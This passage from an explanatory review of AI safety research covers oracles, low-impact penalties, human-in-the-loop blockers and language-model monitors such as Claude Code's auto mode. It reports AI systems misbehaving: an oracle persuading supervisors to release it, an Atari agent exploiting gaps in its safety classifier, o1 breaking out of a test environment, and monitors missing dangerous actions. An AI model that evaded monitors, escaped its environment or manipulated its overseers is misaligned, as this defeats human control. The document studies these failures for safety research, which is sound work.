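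Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even perfectly rational behaviour leaves a whole family of possible rewards:

*r*<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (expected *h* of the next state) − *h*(*s*)

Here *r* is the true reward, β is the discount factor and *h* can be any function that gives each state a number. The agent gains this amount on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so the amounts cancel out over time and the best policy stays the same. When researchers already know the reward, they can infer beliefs from behaviour instead. One study assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve, and estimated what they believed about their own serving strategies.

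A model can also predict people's behaviour well while misjudging what they value. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that if a model leaves out something relevant, the reward it learns may include the effects of people's beliefs or the constraints on them. For example, a commuter who takes the bus because they can't afford a car may appear to prefer buses.

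Russell's group has studied people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first assume only that the viewer's choices improve until, on average, they are almost as good as always making the best choice. A machine can then do nearly as well as the viewer by recommending the viewer's last choice. But they prove that, under this assumption, no method is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer likes each genre. For example, if the viewer ends up watching only thrillers, the machine can't tell whether they like comedy almost as much.

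The machine can do better if the viewer keeps making softmax mistakes, where the worse an option is, the less often the viewer picks it. The machine can then estimate the value of every genre from how often the viewer picks it, and its average error shrinks over time. The proof assumes that the machine knows how error-prone the viewer is, which it can't work out from behaviour alone.

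## Can an AI be made safe by limiting what it answers or changes?

If designers can't be sure that a machine has learned what people want, they can try to restrict what it does. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong worked on two such restrictions throughout the first nine months of 2017. They were the oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, and low-impact AI, which completes a task while changing little else in the world. His colleague Eric Drexler wanted to narrow each system's task by having many specialised systems do the work of one general agent.

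### Answers that make themselves true

An oracle has no body or internet connection, but people act on its answers, and this can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a government asks an oracle whether a certain bank will survive the month, publishes the answer, and rewards the oracle if it is right. Without a forecast, the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. A forecast of survival reassures customers and cuts that chance to 5 per cent, while a forecast of failure makes them withdraw their money and raises it to 99 per cent.

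| Oracle's answer | Chance of being right if published | Chance of being right if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank will survive" | 95% | 90% |
| "The bank will fail" | 99% | 10% |

An oracle that maximises its reward will predict that a bank will fail, even without any hostility towards it, and the prediction will ruin a bank that would probably have survived. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks usually want the opposite, a warning that proves false because it leads somebody to prevent the event.

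Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider a worse case, in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, at least one message would get people to release it, perhaps through trickery or blackmail, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will then send that message. Nobody knows how realistic this is, although in informal role-playing games the person acting as the oracle has persuaded the supervisor surprisingly often. They chose these assumptions because a design that is safe under them should also be safe with a weaker machine.

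### Scoring only the hidden answers

Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, gets a reward only when nobody sees its answer. After the oracle answers, a random device decides whether to hide the answer. Usually it does not. The oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Occasionally the device hides the answer for good, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores it. The reward is

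*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it is not, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is the scoring rule. The rule has to be "proper", which means that the oracle expects the best score when it reports its honest average estimate. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². If *F* is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an answer of 5 scores −25, while an answer of 0 or 10 scores −50 on average.

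The oracle therefore scores highest by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. Suppose the device hides one answer in 100 and a correct answer about the bank scores 1. Predicting survival has an expected score of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and predicting failure has an expected score of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A message that persuades people to release the oracle scores nothing, because the oracle shuts down without reward before anybody reads it. This assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

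Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, since a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 would earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. An oracle scored on published answers could have been right by forecasting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would also have raised the company's profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to forecast 10.5, but investors who take its answer of 6 as a forecast of the actual profit will be wrong.

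The design also requires many questions, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the device hides one in 100, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions, or 274 years at one question a day. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 questions yield no scored answer.

| Share of answers hidden | Questions needed for 1,000 scored answers | Answers people can read |
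|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Designers can shorten the wait by asking several questions at once and hiding all the answers together, which the paper allows. With 26 questions a day, the wait falls from 274 years to about ten and a half. But the scored answers would be less varied than the same number collected on separate days, since a recession would affect all 26 companies at once. Designers could also hide every answer at first and hide fewer once the oracle had become accurate, but nobody could use it until then.

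People also have to follow certain rules when an answer is hidden. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody still has to test the treatment, because otherwise there is no result to score the oracle's answer against. Nobody can ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict this and answer for a world in which people have read the second one's answer. If the hidden answer is urgent, people have to do without it.

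*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only within the world model that the machine uses for planning. People could then read every answer, but their quality would depend on how well that model predicts a world in which nobody reads them.

### Choosing from a short list

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged harmless. In the extreme case these are "yes" and "no", neither of which is likely to talk anybody into anything. If the oracle has to choose the share that will rise most in the next week, its reward could be

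*R* = (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of companies on the list and *r* is the rank of the one it chose. With five companies, the best choice earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst nothing.

People read every answer and can score it, so this oracle can learn much faster than the counterfactual one. But its predictions can again make themselves true, for instance if investors rush to buy the share it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The bank question fails this test because the better prediction is "survive" if the oracle says nothing, but "fail" once people are listening.

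An oracle that chooses from a list can also handle questions whose answers nobody can mark right or wrong. To find the most promising of several research projects, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder doesn't need to define "better" in advance.

A longer list of possible answers is more useful but more dangerous, and nobody knows how short a message could manipulate a person. Suppose the designers trust 5-bit messages, which allow 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can't, each oracle may supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same over several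 questions if its reward depended on later ones, so each reward has to be final before the next question.

### Measuring how much an AI changes

Many useful machines have to do more than answer questions. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper they had written two years earlier, looked for a way to make such machines safe without listing everything they must not do. A very powerful spam filter could get rid of spam by shutting down the internet. Its designers could forbid that, but they would then have to think of the next disaster, and the one after. Armstrong and Levinstein instead subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

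*U* = *u* − μ*R*

Here *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures impact and μ (mu) sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on *u* so that success can never outweigh an enormous impact.

Suppose that filtering messages one at a time has a *u* of 0.95 and an *R* of 0.01, while shutting down the internet has a *u* of 1 and an *R* of 0.9. With μ at 1, filtering scores 0.94 and the shutdown 0.1. With μ at 0.05, the shutdown scores higher, at 0.955 to filtering's 0.9495. With μ above 95, the machine does nothing, because even for filtering the penalty μ*R* is larger than *u*.

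Real designers would not know these numbers. They could start with a very high μ and lower it until the machine did something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the next step down might be dangerous. There might be no safe setting if just the news that the machine had done something was enough to affect politics or AI development.

To measure *R*, the machine compares two futures, one in which somebody has switched it on and one in which the switch failed. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the second future is a real possibility with a definite probability.

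The two futures always differ in some way, because any action moves atoms about. The machine therefore describes each future only by a very long list of measurements, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The measurements need not be important in themselves. The hope is that a machine could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. One version of the penalty is

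*R* = max<sub>v</sub> |*P*(*v* | on) − *P*(*v* | off)|

where *v* is one possible combination of all the measurements. The formula finds the combination whose probability changes most. It uses probabilities so that the machine is not penalised for accidents. If it serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this swings a very close election, the effect is large but nobody could have predicted it.

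This version can give a large change a tiny penalty. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely with the machine off, and a million entirely different ones are equally likely with it on. No single probability changes by more than one in a million, so the penalty is tiny, although the two futures have nothing in common. Adding up all the changes would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that gentler versions of the formula might work.

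They also suggest measuring impact by how hard it is to detect. If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little lasting influence. Similarly, an AI's impact could be measured by how much data a very good reasoner would need, fifty years later, to tell whether anyone had ever switched the machine on. A third possibility is to check that knowing the machine was on makes little difference to a wide range of possible human goals.

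### Getting something large from low-impact machines

An AI that changes almost nothing would be little use against an asteroid heading for Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein propose splitting the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser at the asteroid, and Bob the vertical one. Each calculates its own impact as if the other were off.

If Bob is off, the laser will miss no matter what Alice does. Alice therefore calculates that giving the correct coordinate will have almost no impact, and giving it completes her task. The same is true for Bob. The designers switch both on and the laser hits the asteroid. Taking over the world would still count against Alice, because that would have a large effect even with Bob off. The scheme fails if the machines are robots that can see each other, because each would be assuming the other is off when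 it could see that it is on.

Another method allows a machine one particular kind of success. Suppose the machine recommends one of 1,000 shares, and its owners announce "the advice was good" if that share beats all the others. A random choice would succeed once in 1,000 times. The designers tell the machine to compare its future with the one in which a random choice succeeded and led to the announcement. The machine can then make success much more likely, but the world should otherwise look as it would have after a lucky guess.

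Several low-impact machines might also add up to a large impact that nobody intended. Making each machine indifferent to the others could prevent this, but Armstrong and Levinstein regarded that as a patch. They observed that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

### Objections and later penalties

Using the world in which the machine is off as the baseline causes two problems. If the switch failed, the designers would probably notice and try again, so the machine has to ignore this when it models that world. The machine is also penalized for changes it was meant to make. If it cures a dying patient, it could reduce its penalty by making sure she dies anyway.

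Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind addressed the second difficulty in 2018 by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the patient is well, doing nothing leaves her alive, so killing her would add to the penalty. They also changed the penalty so that the agent loses reward for making situations unreachable, which means it loses more for smashing a vase than for moving it.

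Alexander Turner and colleagues then proposed a penalty based on what the agent could achieve if it had other goals:

penalty = average over *i* of |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, nothing)|

Here *Q*<sub>i</sub> is the same quantity that Q-learning estimates, but for goal *i*. An action that gives the agent a lot of power, such as disabling its off switch, changes how well it could achieve many goals, so the penalty is large. This method doesn't need the list of billions of measurements, and the agent can learn the *Q*<sub>i</sub> values in the usual way.

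The new baseline is also flawed, because doing nothing is not always safe. For an agent driving a car, it could mean letting go of the wheel, which is a poor standard of low impact. The experiments also used gridworlds and simple games, in which doing nothing is one of the available moves. In their 2023 review, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel still considered the idea hard to formalise, especially in a form that people could build into an AI system.

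### Drexler's services

Drexler was due to present his drafts on AI services at a seminar series with DeepMind in autumn 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, and he kept adding to them until November 2018. The collected version, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), uses translation to show how a system can have broad knowledge while performing only a narrow task. Translation may require knowledge of chemistry for one text and law for the next, and a machine might eventually have more of both than any human expert, but it would still only turn one text into another and then stop.

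Drexler expects stronger optimisation to narrow a translation system further, because any time it spends on other things is wasted. Its components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, mostly concerns goals that reach far into the future. Drexler replies that a system can be extremely intelligent while pursuing only a short-term, bounded goal, which those steps would not help it achieve.

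Drexler argues that new abilities could come from AI services themselves, because AI development is a collection of tasks that such services can gradually take over. One system might design a component and another test it, while people decide what to build. AI could then improve AI faster and faster without any program rewriting itself. A drug company, for example, could use one service to propose molecules, a second to predict their side effects, and a third to check the work of the other two for errors. The company could test each service separately and limit the information each one had.

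Drexler accepted that dangers would remain. Services could help criminals, make products more addictive, or unexpectedly behave like an agent when combined. People could also use them to build a general agent. He thought somebody would do so unless actively prevented, because so many people want to, but he denied that there was a strong practical reason to build one.

### Would people prefer an agent?

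*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports Drexler's view from 2017 correspondence, but also the worry of Bostrom and the writer Gwern that competing companies may be unable to resist turning their tools into agents. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* further argues that agents will be more intelligent and efficient than systems that only advise. *Tools want to become agents* describes how a similar pressure can arise from the tool's own planning. A program that looks for the best plan will consider all its owner's resources, and the program itself is one of the most useful, so the best plan may be to let it act.

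Richard Ngo set out the fullest reply in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler. He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anybody built a single superhuman system. But he thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and he couldn't see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes.

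Ngo also expected companies to take people out of the process. If one machine sets strategy, another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, shareholders have no reason to keep the chief executive. The company may end up with a single system whose goal is to maximise profit. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

Large language models have mostly supported the view of Drexler's critics on how general ability would arise. Drexler had imagined a specialised system for each kind of work, but a single language model can translate, summarise and write code. Four years after his report, he reviewed it in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and accepted that this weakened his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build. He thought the world still looked like one of AI services, but that general agents were likely, and easier to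 build than he had expected.

By 2026 people were using agents widely. A user gives an agent a goal, and it plans the steps, operates software and continues until it finishes or gets stuck. The models in Biyani and colleagues' shutdown tests were doing software work of this kind. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that supports a book on the dangers of superintelligence, attributes the trend to user demand, which makes agents good business. Bostrom, Gwern and Ngo were right about how strong that demand would be, and Drexler was wrong.

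The spread of agents doesn't refute his whole model, because he always counted agents with bounded tasks among the services. An agent that repairs a fault in a program and then stops is closer to his translator than to Bostrom's paperclip maker. Developers also use AI to produce training data and judge the output of other models, much as he predicted. His model is harder to reconcile with evidence on whether limiting an AI's task also limits how it behaves. If Anyone Builds It cites OpenAI's model o1, which had a limited task but broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, something the testers had not planned.

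### Present proposals for AI that does not act

The best-known current proposal is close to an oracle. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving the probabilities of different answers instead of only the most likely one. Researchers could consult it directly. It could also check an agent's proposed actions by estimating the probability that each would cause harm and blocking any for which that probability was too high.

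This second use allows for other people building agents, which the oracle papers of 2017 didn't address. But safety then depends on the accuracy of the estimates, particularly for rare disasters, for which there is little data. And if people read the answers directly, a forecast might still start a bank run, even when the system is designed only to describe the world and has no incentive to cause one.

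Drexler now favours "open agency", in which many models divide the work and people make the important decisions. Some models compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. Drexler argues that the models would find it hard to conspire if they had different knowledge and roles and the critics had no memory of earlier rounds. Unlike Bengio's proposal, open agency allows some of the parts to be agents. It may also be easier to adopt, because companies can assemble it from models they already have. But they will be tempted to remove the human decisions when these slow the work.

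Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would use the law to resist that temptation. In 2025 he called for society not to build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and instead to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Regulators would find autonomy the hardest to control because it is easy to add later. A short program can query a question-answering system for the best next step, carry it out, report the result and repeat.

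## Can human supervision prevent disasters while an agent is learning?

Oracles and low-impact AI restrict what a finished system does, but an agent can also cause harm while it is still learning. An agent that learns by trial and error normally finds out that an action is terrible by taking it. This hardly matters in a video game, where a program can lose thousands of lives before it plays well, but a self-driving car that learned this way would hit pedestrians before it learned to avoid them.

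William Saunders, one of Owain Evans's interns at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), explains in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that a standard agent has to run people over many times before the penalty changes its behaviour. Once it has learned to avoid people, its new experience contains no collisions, so it gradually forgets that collisions are bad and has to cause a few more to relearn this.

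Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that engineers can't rely on simulators to train agents for many tasks, because nobody can simulate people accurately enough, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. An agent could start by copying a careful human driver, but any departure from the driver's example may be dangerous, and further trial and error may bring dangerous behaviour back. Evans's group therefore studied the safeguard that learner drivers have, a person who watches and can take over.

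### A person between the agent and the world

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier, Evans and colleagues, 2017) sets out a general framework for supervising an agent while it learns. A program sits between the agent and its environment and passes messages both ways. A person can use it to change the actions that reach the environment, or the states and rewards that reach the agent. This requires no knowledge of how the agent works inside, so the same program can supervise any reinforcement learning agent.

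One example is a gridworld where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 200 for falling into lava. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the person blocks the move. The agent stays where it is but still receives the penalty, so it becomes less likely to try again. A safely interruptible agent, by contrast, should learn nothing from an interruption. The program also records the blocked move in a table. Once the table contains every fatal move, the person can stop watching.

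The person's knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose their estimate of each action's long-term value is wrong by at most 1 point, and they block every action they rate more than 2 points below their top-rated one. They never block the best action, because at worst they rate it 1 point too low and another action 1 point too high. Every action they allow is at most 4 points worse than the best.

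Abel and colleagues tested blocking in Catcher, a simple game similar to Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the paddle exceeding a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent played almost as well as a protected one, but its total score over that period was about five times worse. A short program could check the speed, so no person took part. The experiment showed that blocking need not disrupt learning, but it did not measure how much work blocking would be for a person.

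### Training a replacement for the person

*Trial without Error* put people in that role. Its method, which Saunders and colleagues called Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning, has three stages:

1. A person watches the agent from the beginning of its training. Whenever it is about to do something catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe action and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The researchers pause the game and train a second program, the Blocker, on a record of what the person blocked and what they allowed. The Blocker is a classifier, meaning a program that sorts cases into categories, here "catastrophic" and "safe".
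3. The Blocker takes over from the person and checks every action for the rest of the agent's training and afterwards.

A catastrophe was anything the person considered unacceptable even from a beginner, such as a learner driver hitting a pedestrian. Driving slowly would be a tolerable mistake.

The Blocker scores each action by how likely it is to be catastrophic, and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted it to miss almost no catastrophic actions. They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which also blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

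They tried the method on three Atari video games. Saunders and Girish Sastry watched the agent themselves for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could react. The Blocker then supervised the agent at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
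| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | More than 10,000, or one every 200 frames | One every 10,000 frames |

The researchers chose these catastrophes because a person can prevent each of them at the last moment, for instance by moving the paddle up. Many real accidents are harder to prevent. A fast car may be unable to stop in time once the danger is obvious, so the supervisor has to recognise the danger earlier, which requires a much better understanding of driving.

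### Why a penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that, after the first stage, were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in a whole game, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely. The comparison is weaker for Space Invaders, where the learning program reduced every reward or penalty to 1 point.

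To find out why, the researchers counted how often the protected Pong agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone after it had mastered the game. It tried about 12 times in 1,000 games. The figure was 79 when they removed the randomness from its choices, 3 when they stopped it from learning any further, and zero when they did both. Continued learning was therefore the likely cause, as the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the zone. The Blocker did not forget, because its training had ended.

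Without retraining, the Pong Blocker also worked on agents of other designs. One of these agents had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker still stopped all of its attempts to enter.

### The failure in Road Runner

In Road Runner, a bird runs from a coyote and collects birdseed. Agents often discover that dying at a particular moment sends them back to repeat part of the first level, where they can earn more points than on the harder second level. Saunders and colleagues hoped that the Blocker would prevent this trick.

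Their first full attempt worked well for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The training examples had included few or no deaths like this, and the Blocker failed to prevent them. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

The agent found a gap in the Blocker by trying actions partly at random and repeating whatever earned points, without any plan to deceive. The more reward a forbidden action earns, the more strongly an agent's learning will favour any version of it that the classifier misses.

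The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. That is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but over 16 million frames it would still mean about 1,600 deaths.

### What supervision costs

The time a person must spend watching, *C*, is

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

Here *t* is the time needed to judge one observation, *N* is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and ρ (rho) is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and *N* was 120. The total is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

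The human supervisor spends most of this time watching safe behaviour, so a careful agent takes longer to supervise than a reckless one. After 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples to teach the Blocker one very simple rule would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is 111 days without a break, or most of a year at eight hours a day.

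Space Invaders had a similar difficulty. After the person had blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, so the Blocker had no examples involving the other two barriers to learn from. Waiting for such examples would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers instead started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right, which is easy in a game but may not be possible elsewhere.

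Saunders and colleagues also considered a harder case, Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and they estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds a frame, it would take two and a half years of continuous watching. They concluded that their method as it stood would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied environments.

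The donor who compared AI safety organisations praised the idea in this paper at the end of 2017, but was most impressed that the researchers had published their conclusion that it would not scale, because negative results are so rarely published. The donor took this to mean that the method would not work, which goes further than the paper does. Saunders and colleagues thought that new techniques might make the method practical, such as agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, or a Blocker that learns from fewer examples.

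In the peer-reviewed version of *Trial without Error*, a three-page conference paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) reported only the two successes, Pong and Space Invaders. They also estimated how much labour the Blocker had saved. A person had labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours, and they calculated that supervising all 5 million frames would have taken 125 hours. At that rate, 10,000 frames an hour, it would have taken 500 hours, so their figure is right only if the person had to judge one frame in four.

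### Paying to see the reward

People also spend time telling an agent how well it has done. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) uses the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to assess each patient's result. After 200 patients the treatments look almost equally good, and at some point another assessment is no longer worth the money.

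Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper they had first presented at a workshop in 2016, turned this into a general problem. At each step the agent chooses an action and also whether to pay a fixed cost, *c*, to see the reward. Its total is the sum over all steps of

*r*<sub>t</sub> − *i*<sub>t</sub>*c*

where *i*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the agent pays and 0 if it doesn't. Rewards it hasn't seen still count, just as a patient recovers or not whether or not a doctor checks.

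Ordinary methods handle this badly. Paying always makes the current step worse by *c*, so a Q-learning agent learns never to pay and then learns nothing else. Krueger and colleagues proposed that in simple cases the agent should pay only while

*c* × *m* < α × (expected loss from settling on the current favourite now)

*m* is roughly how many more observations would change the agent's choice, and α adjusts how readily the agent seeks them. Suppose that α is 1 and that ten more assessments, costing £50,000 in total, might reverse the doctors' choice of treatment. If settling on a treatment now would lose an expected £20 per future patient, the trial should stop when 1,000 patients remain to be treated, because the expected loss of £20,000 is less than the cost of the assessments. It should continue when 10,000 remain, because the expected loss is then £200,000.

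An agent can also save money by not asking about states it can't avoid. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing that position's value would not change any decision. In small tests, methods based on this idea did better where many states were unavoidable, but worse in another environment, where never paying did remarkably well if the price was high. Krueger and colleagues did not claim to have tested their methods rigorously. Schulze and Evans later had the agent simulate what it might learn by paying. This method was nearly optimal on small problems, but they found obstacles to using it on large ones.

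To be safe, the agent would have to know when to call its supervisor. If it wrongly decides that it doesn't need supervision, nobody may be there to stop a catastrophe, whereas an agent that wrongly decides not to ask to see a reward loses some efficiency.

### What has replaced the observer

Developers have since handed much of the observer's work to other programs, including reward models, which learn from people's judgments to score an agent's behaviour. People can give those judgments later and at their own speed, but by then the agent has already acted. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a paper on self-driving cars, objects to methods in which people only evaluate recordings, because the agent doesn't have enough protection while it explores.

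Robotics researchers still use the idea of intervening while a robot learns. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites both of the 2017 papers. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to take over from a robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control. Unlike the Blocker, this agent keeps learning alongside the robot, which may help in situations nobody had seen before. A person can still take over from both the agent and the robot.

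Language models now do similar work for software agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a language model checks the riskier actions instead. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

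This monitor has the same trade-off as the Blocker's threshold. A quick first check missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and it also stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. A slower second check of the stopped actions reduced false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change to a program has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

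By August 2026 auto mode was the default on most of Anthropic's paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Testers who had already seen fifty or more requests caught only about 5 per cent.

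These are a company's figures for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a person who has to approve everything is a poor safeguard. Saunders and Sastry watched for a few hours and knew exactly what they were looking for.

A monitor that does better than a tired person may still fall far short of the standard in *Trial without Error*, which was zero catastrophes. If an agent attempts twenty dangerous commands and the monitor has an independent 89 per cent chance of catching each, the chance that it catches all twenty is about 10 per cent. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high. Auto mode calls in the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, but this doesn't help when the monitor misclassifies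 a dangerous action as safe.

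## What did the strategy researchers conclude about openness, races, misuse and policy?

Supervising an agent takes time, and a developer in a close race may decide not to spend it. How close the race is depends partly on how much developers share with one another. When OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory at the end of 2015, they promised it would be open. Nick Bostrom examined whether such promises were good for the world in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which *Global Policy* published in early 2017.

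### Openness now and openness near the end

A laboratory can be open about its scientific ideas, source code, data, safety methods, goals and plans, or the abilities of its systems. In 2017 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu published much of their AI research, partly because talented researchers wanted to build a reputation and preferred employers who let them publish. Bostrom points out that even the most open laboratory could go further, for instance by putting webcams and microphones in its meetings.

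Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness helps in the short term. Once somebody has written a program, another person can use it at almost no extra cost, so giving it away spreads the technology faster. Openness may weaken the incentive to pay for new research, because rivals can copy the results, but some companies would still pay. For example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits even if competitors copy the method. Bostrom concludes that a laboratory that chooses to be more open probably speeds up progress, while the effect of a law or norm that pushes everyone towards openness is unclear. He expects faster progress to be good on balance for now, although he lists autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance among the dangers.

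His main worry is about the last stage before superintelligence. Suppose a company has a working system but needs six more months to build and test its controls. It can wait without losing its lead if its nearest rival is two years behind, but if ten rivals have the same algorithms and are a few weeks behind, waiting means giving up the lead, possibly to the least careful of them. The same is true if the controls make the system a hundred times slower. Ten companies would also find it harder than two to agree to wait.

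The usual argument for openness is that it stops a small group from controlling powerful AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna called the fear of such concentrated power justified and noted that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness. Bostrom accepts that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he doubts that a large number of AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems that share the same code may share the same fault. Even a stable balance between them might not protect people, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

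He also describes how openness could help a small group. If the last missing piece is an idea rather than more computing power, a few people could add it to a large body of public work and get ahead of everyone else.

But openness also lets outsiders work on safety. Developers get constant feedback on how well their system performs but much less on how safe it is, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outside experts may correct this. Bostrom therefore judges each kind of openness separately.

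| What the laboratory shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Technology spreads faster | A closer race at the end | Good now, possibly harmful later |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can improve them | May reveal other technical details | Clearly good if little else leaks |
| Abilities and forecasts | Society can prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
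| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust one another | Little | Generally good |

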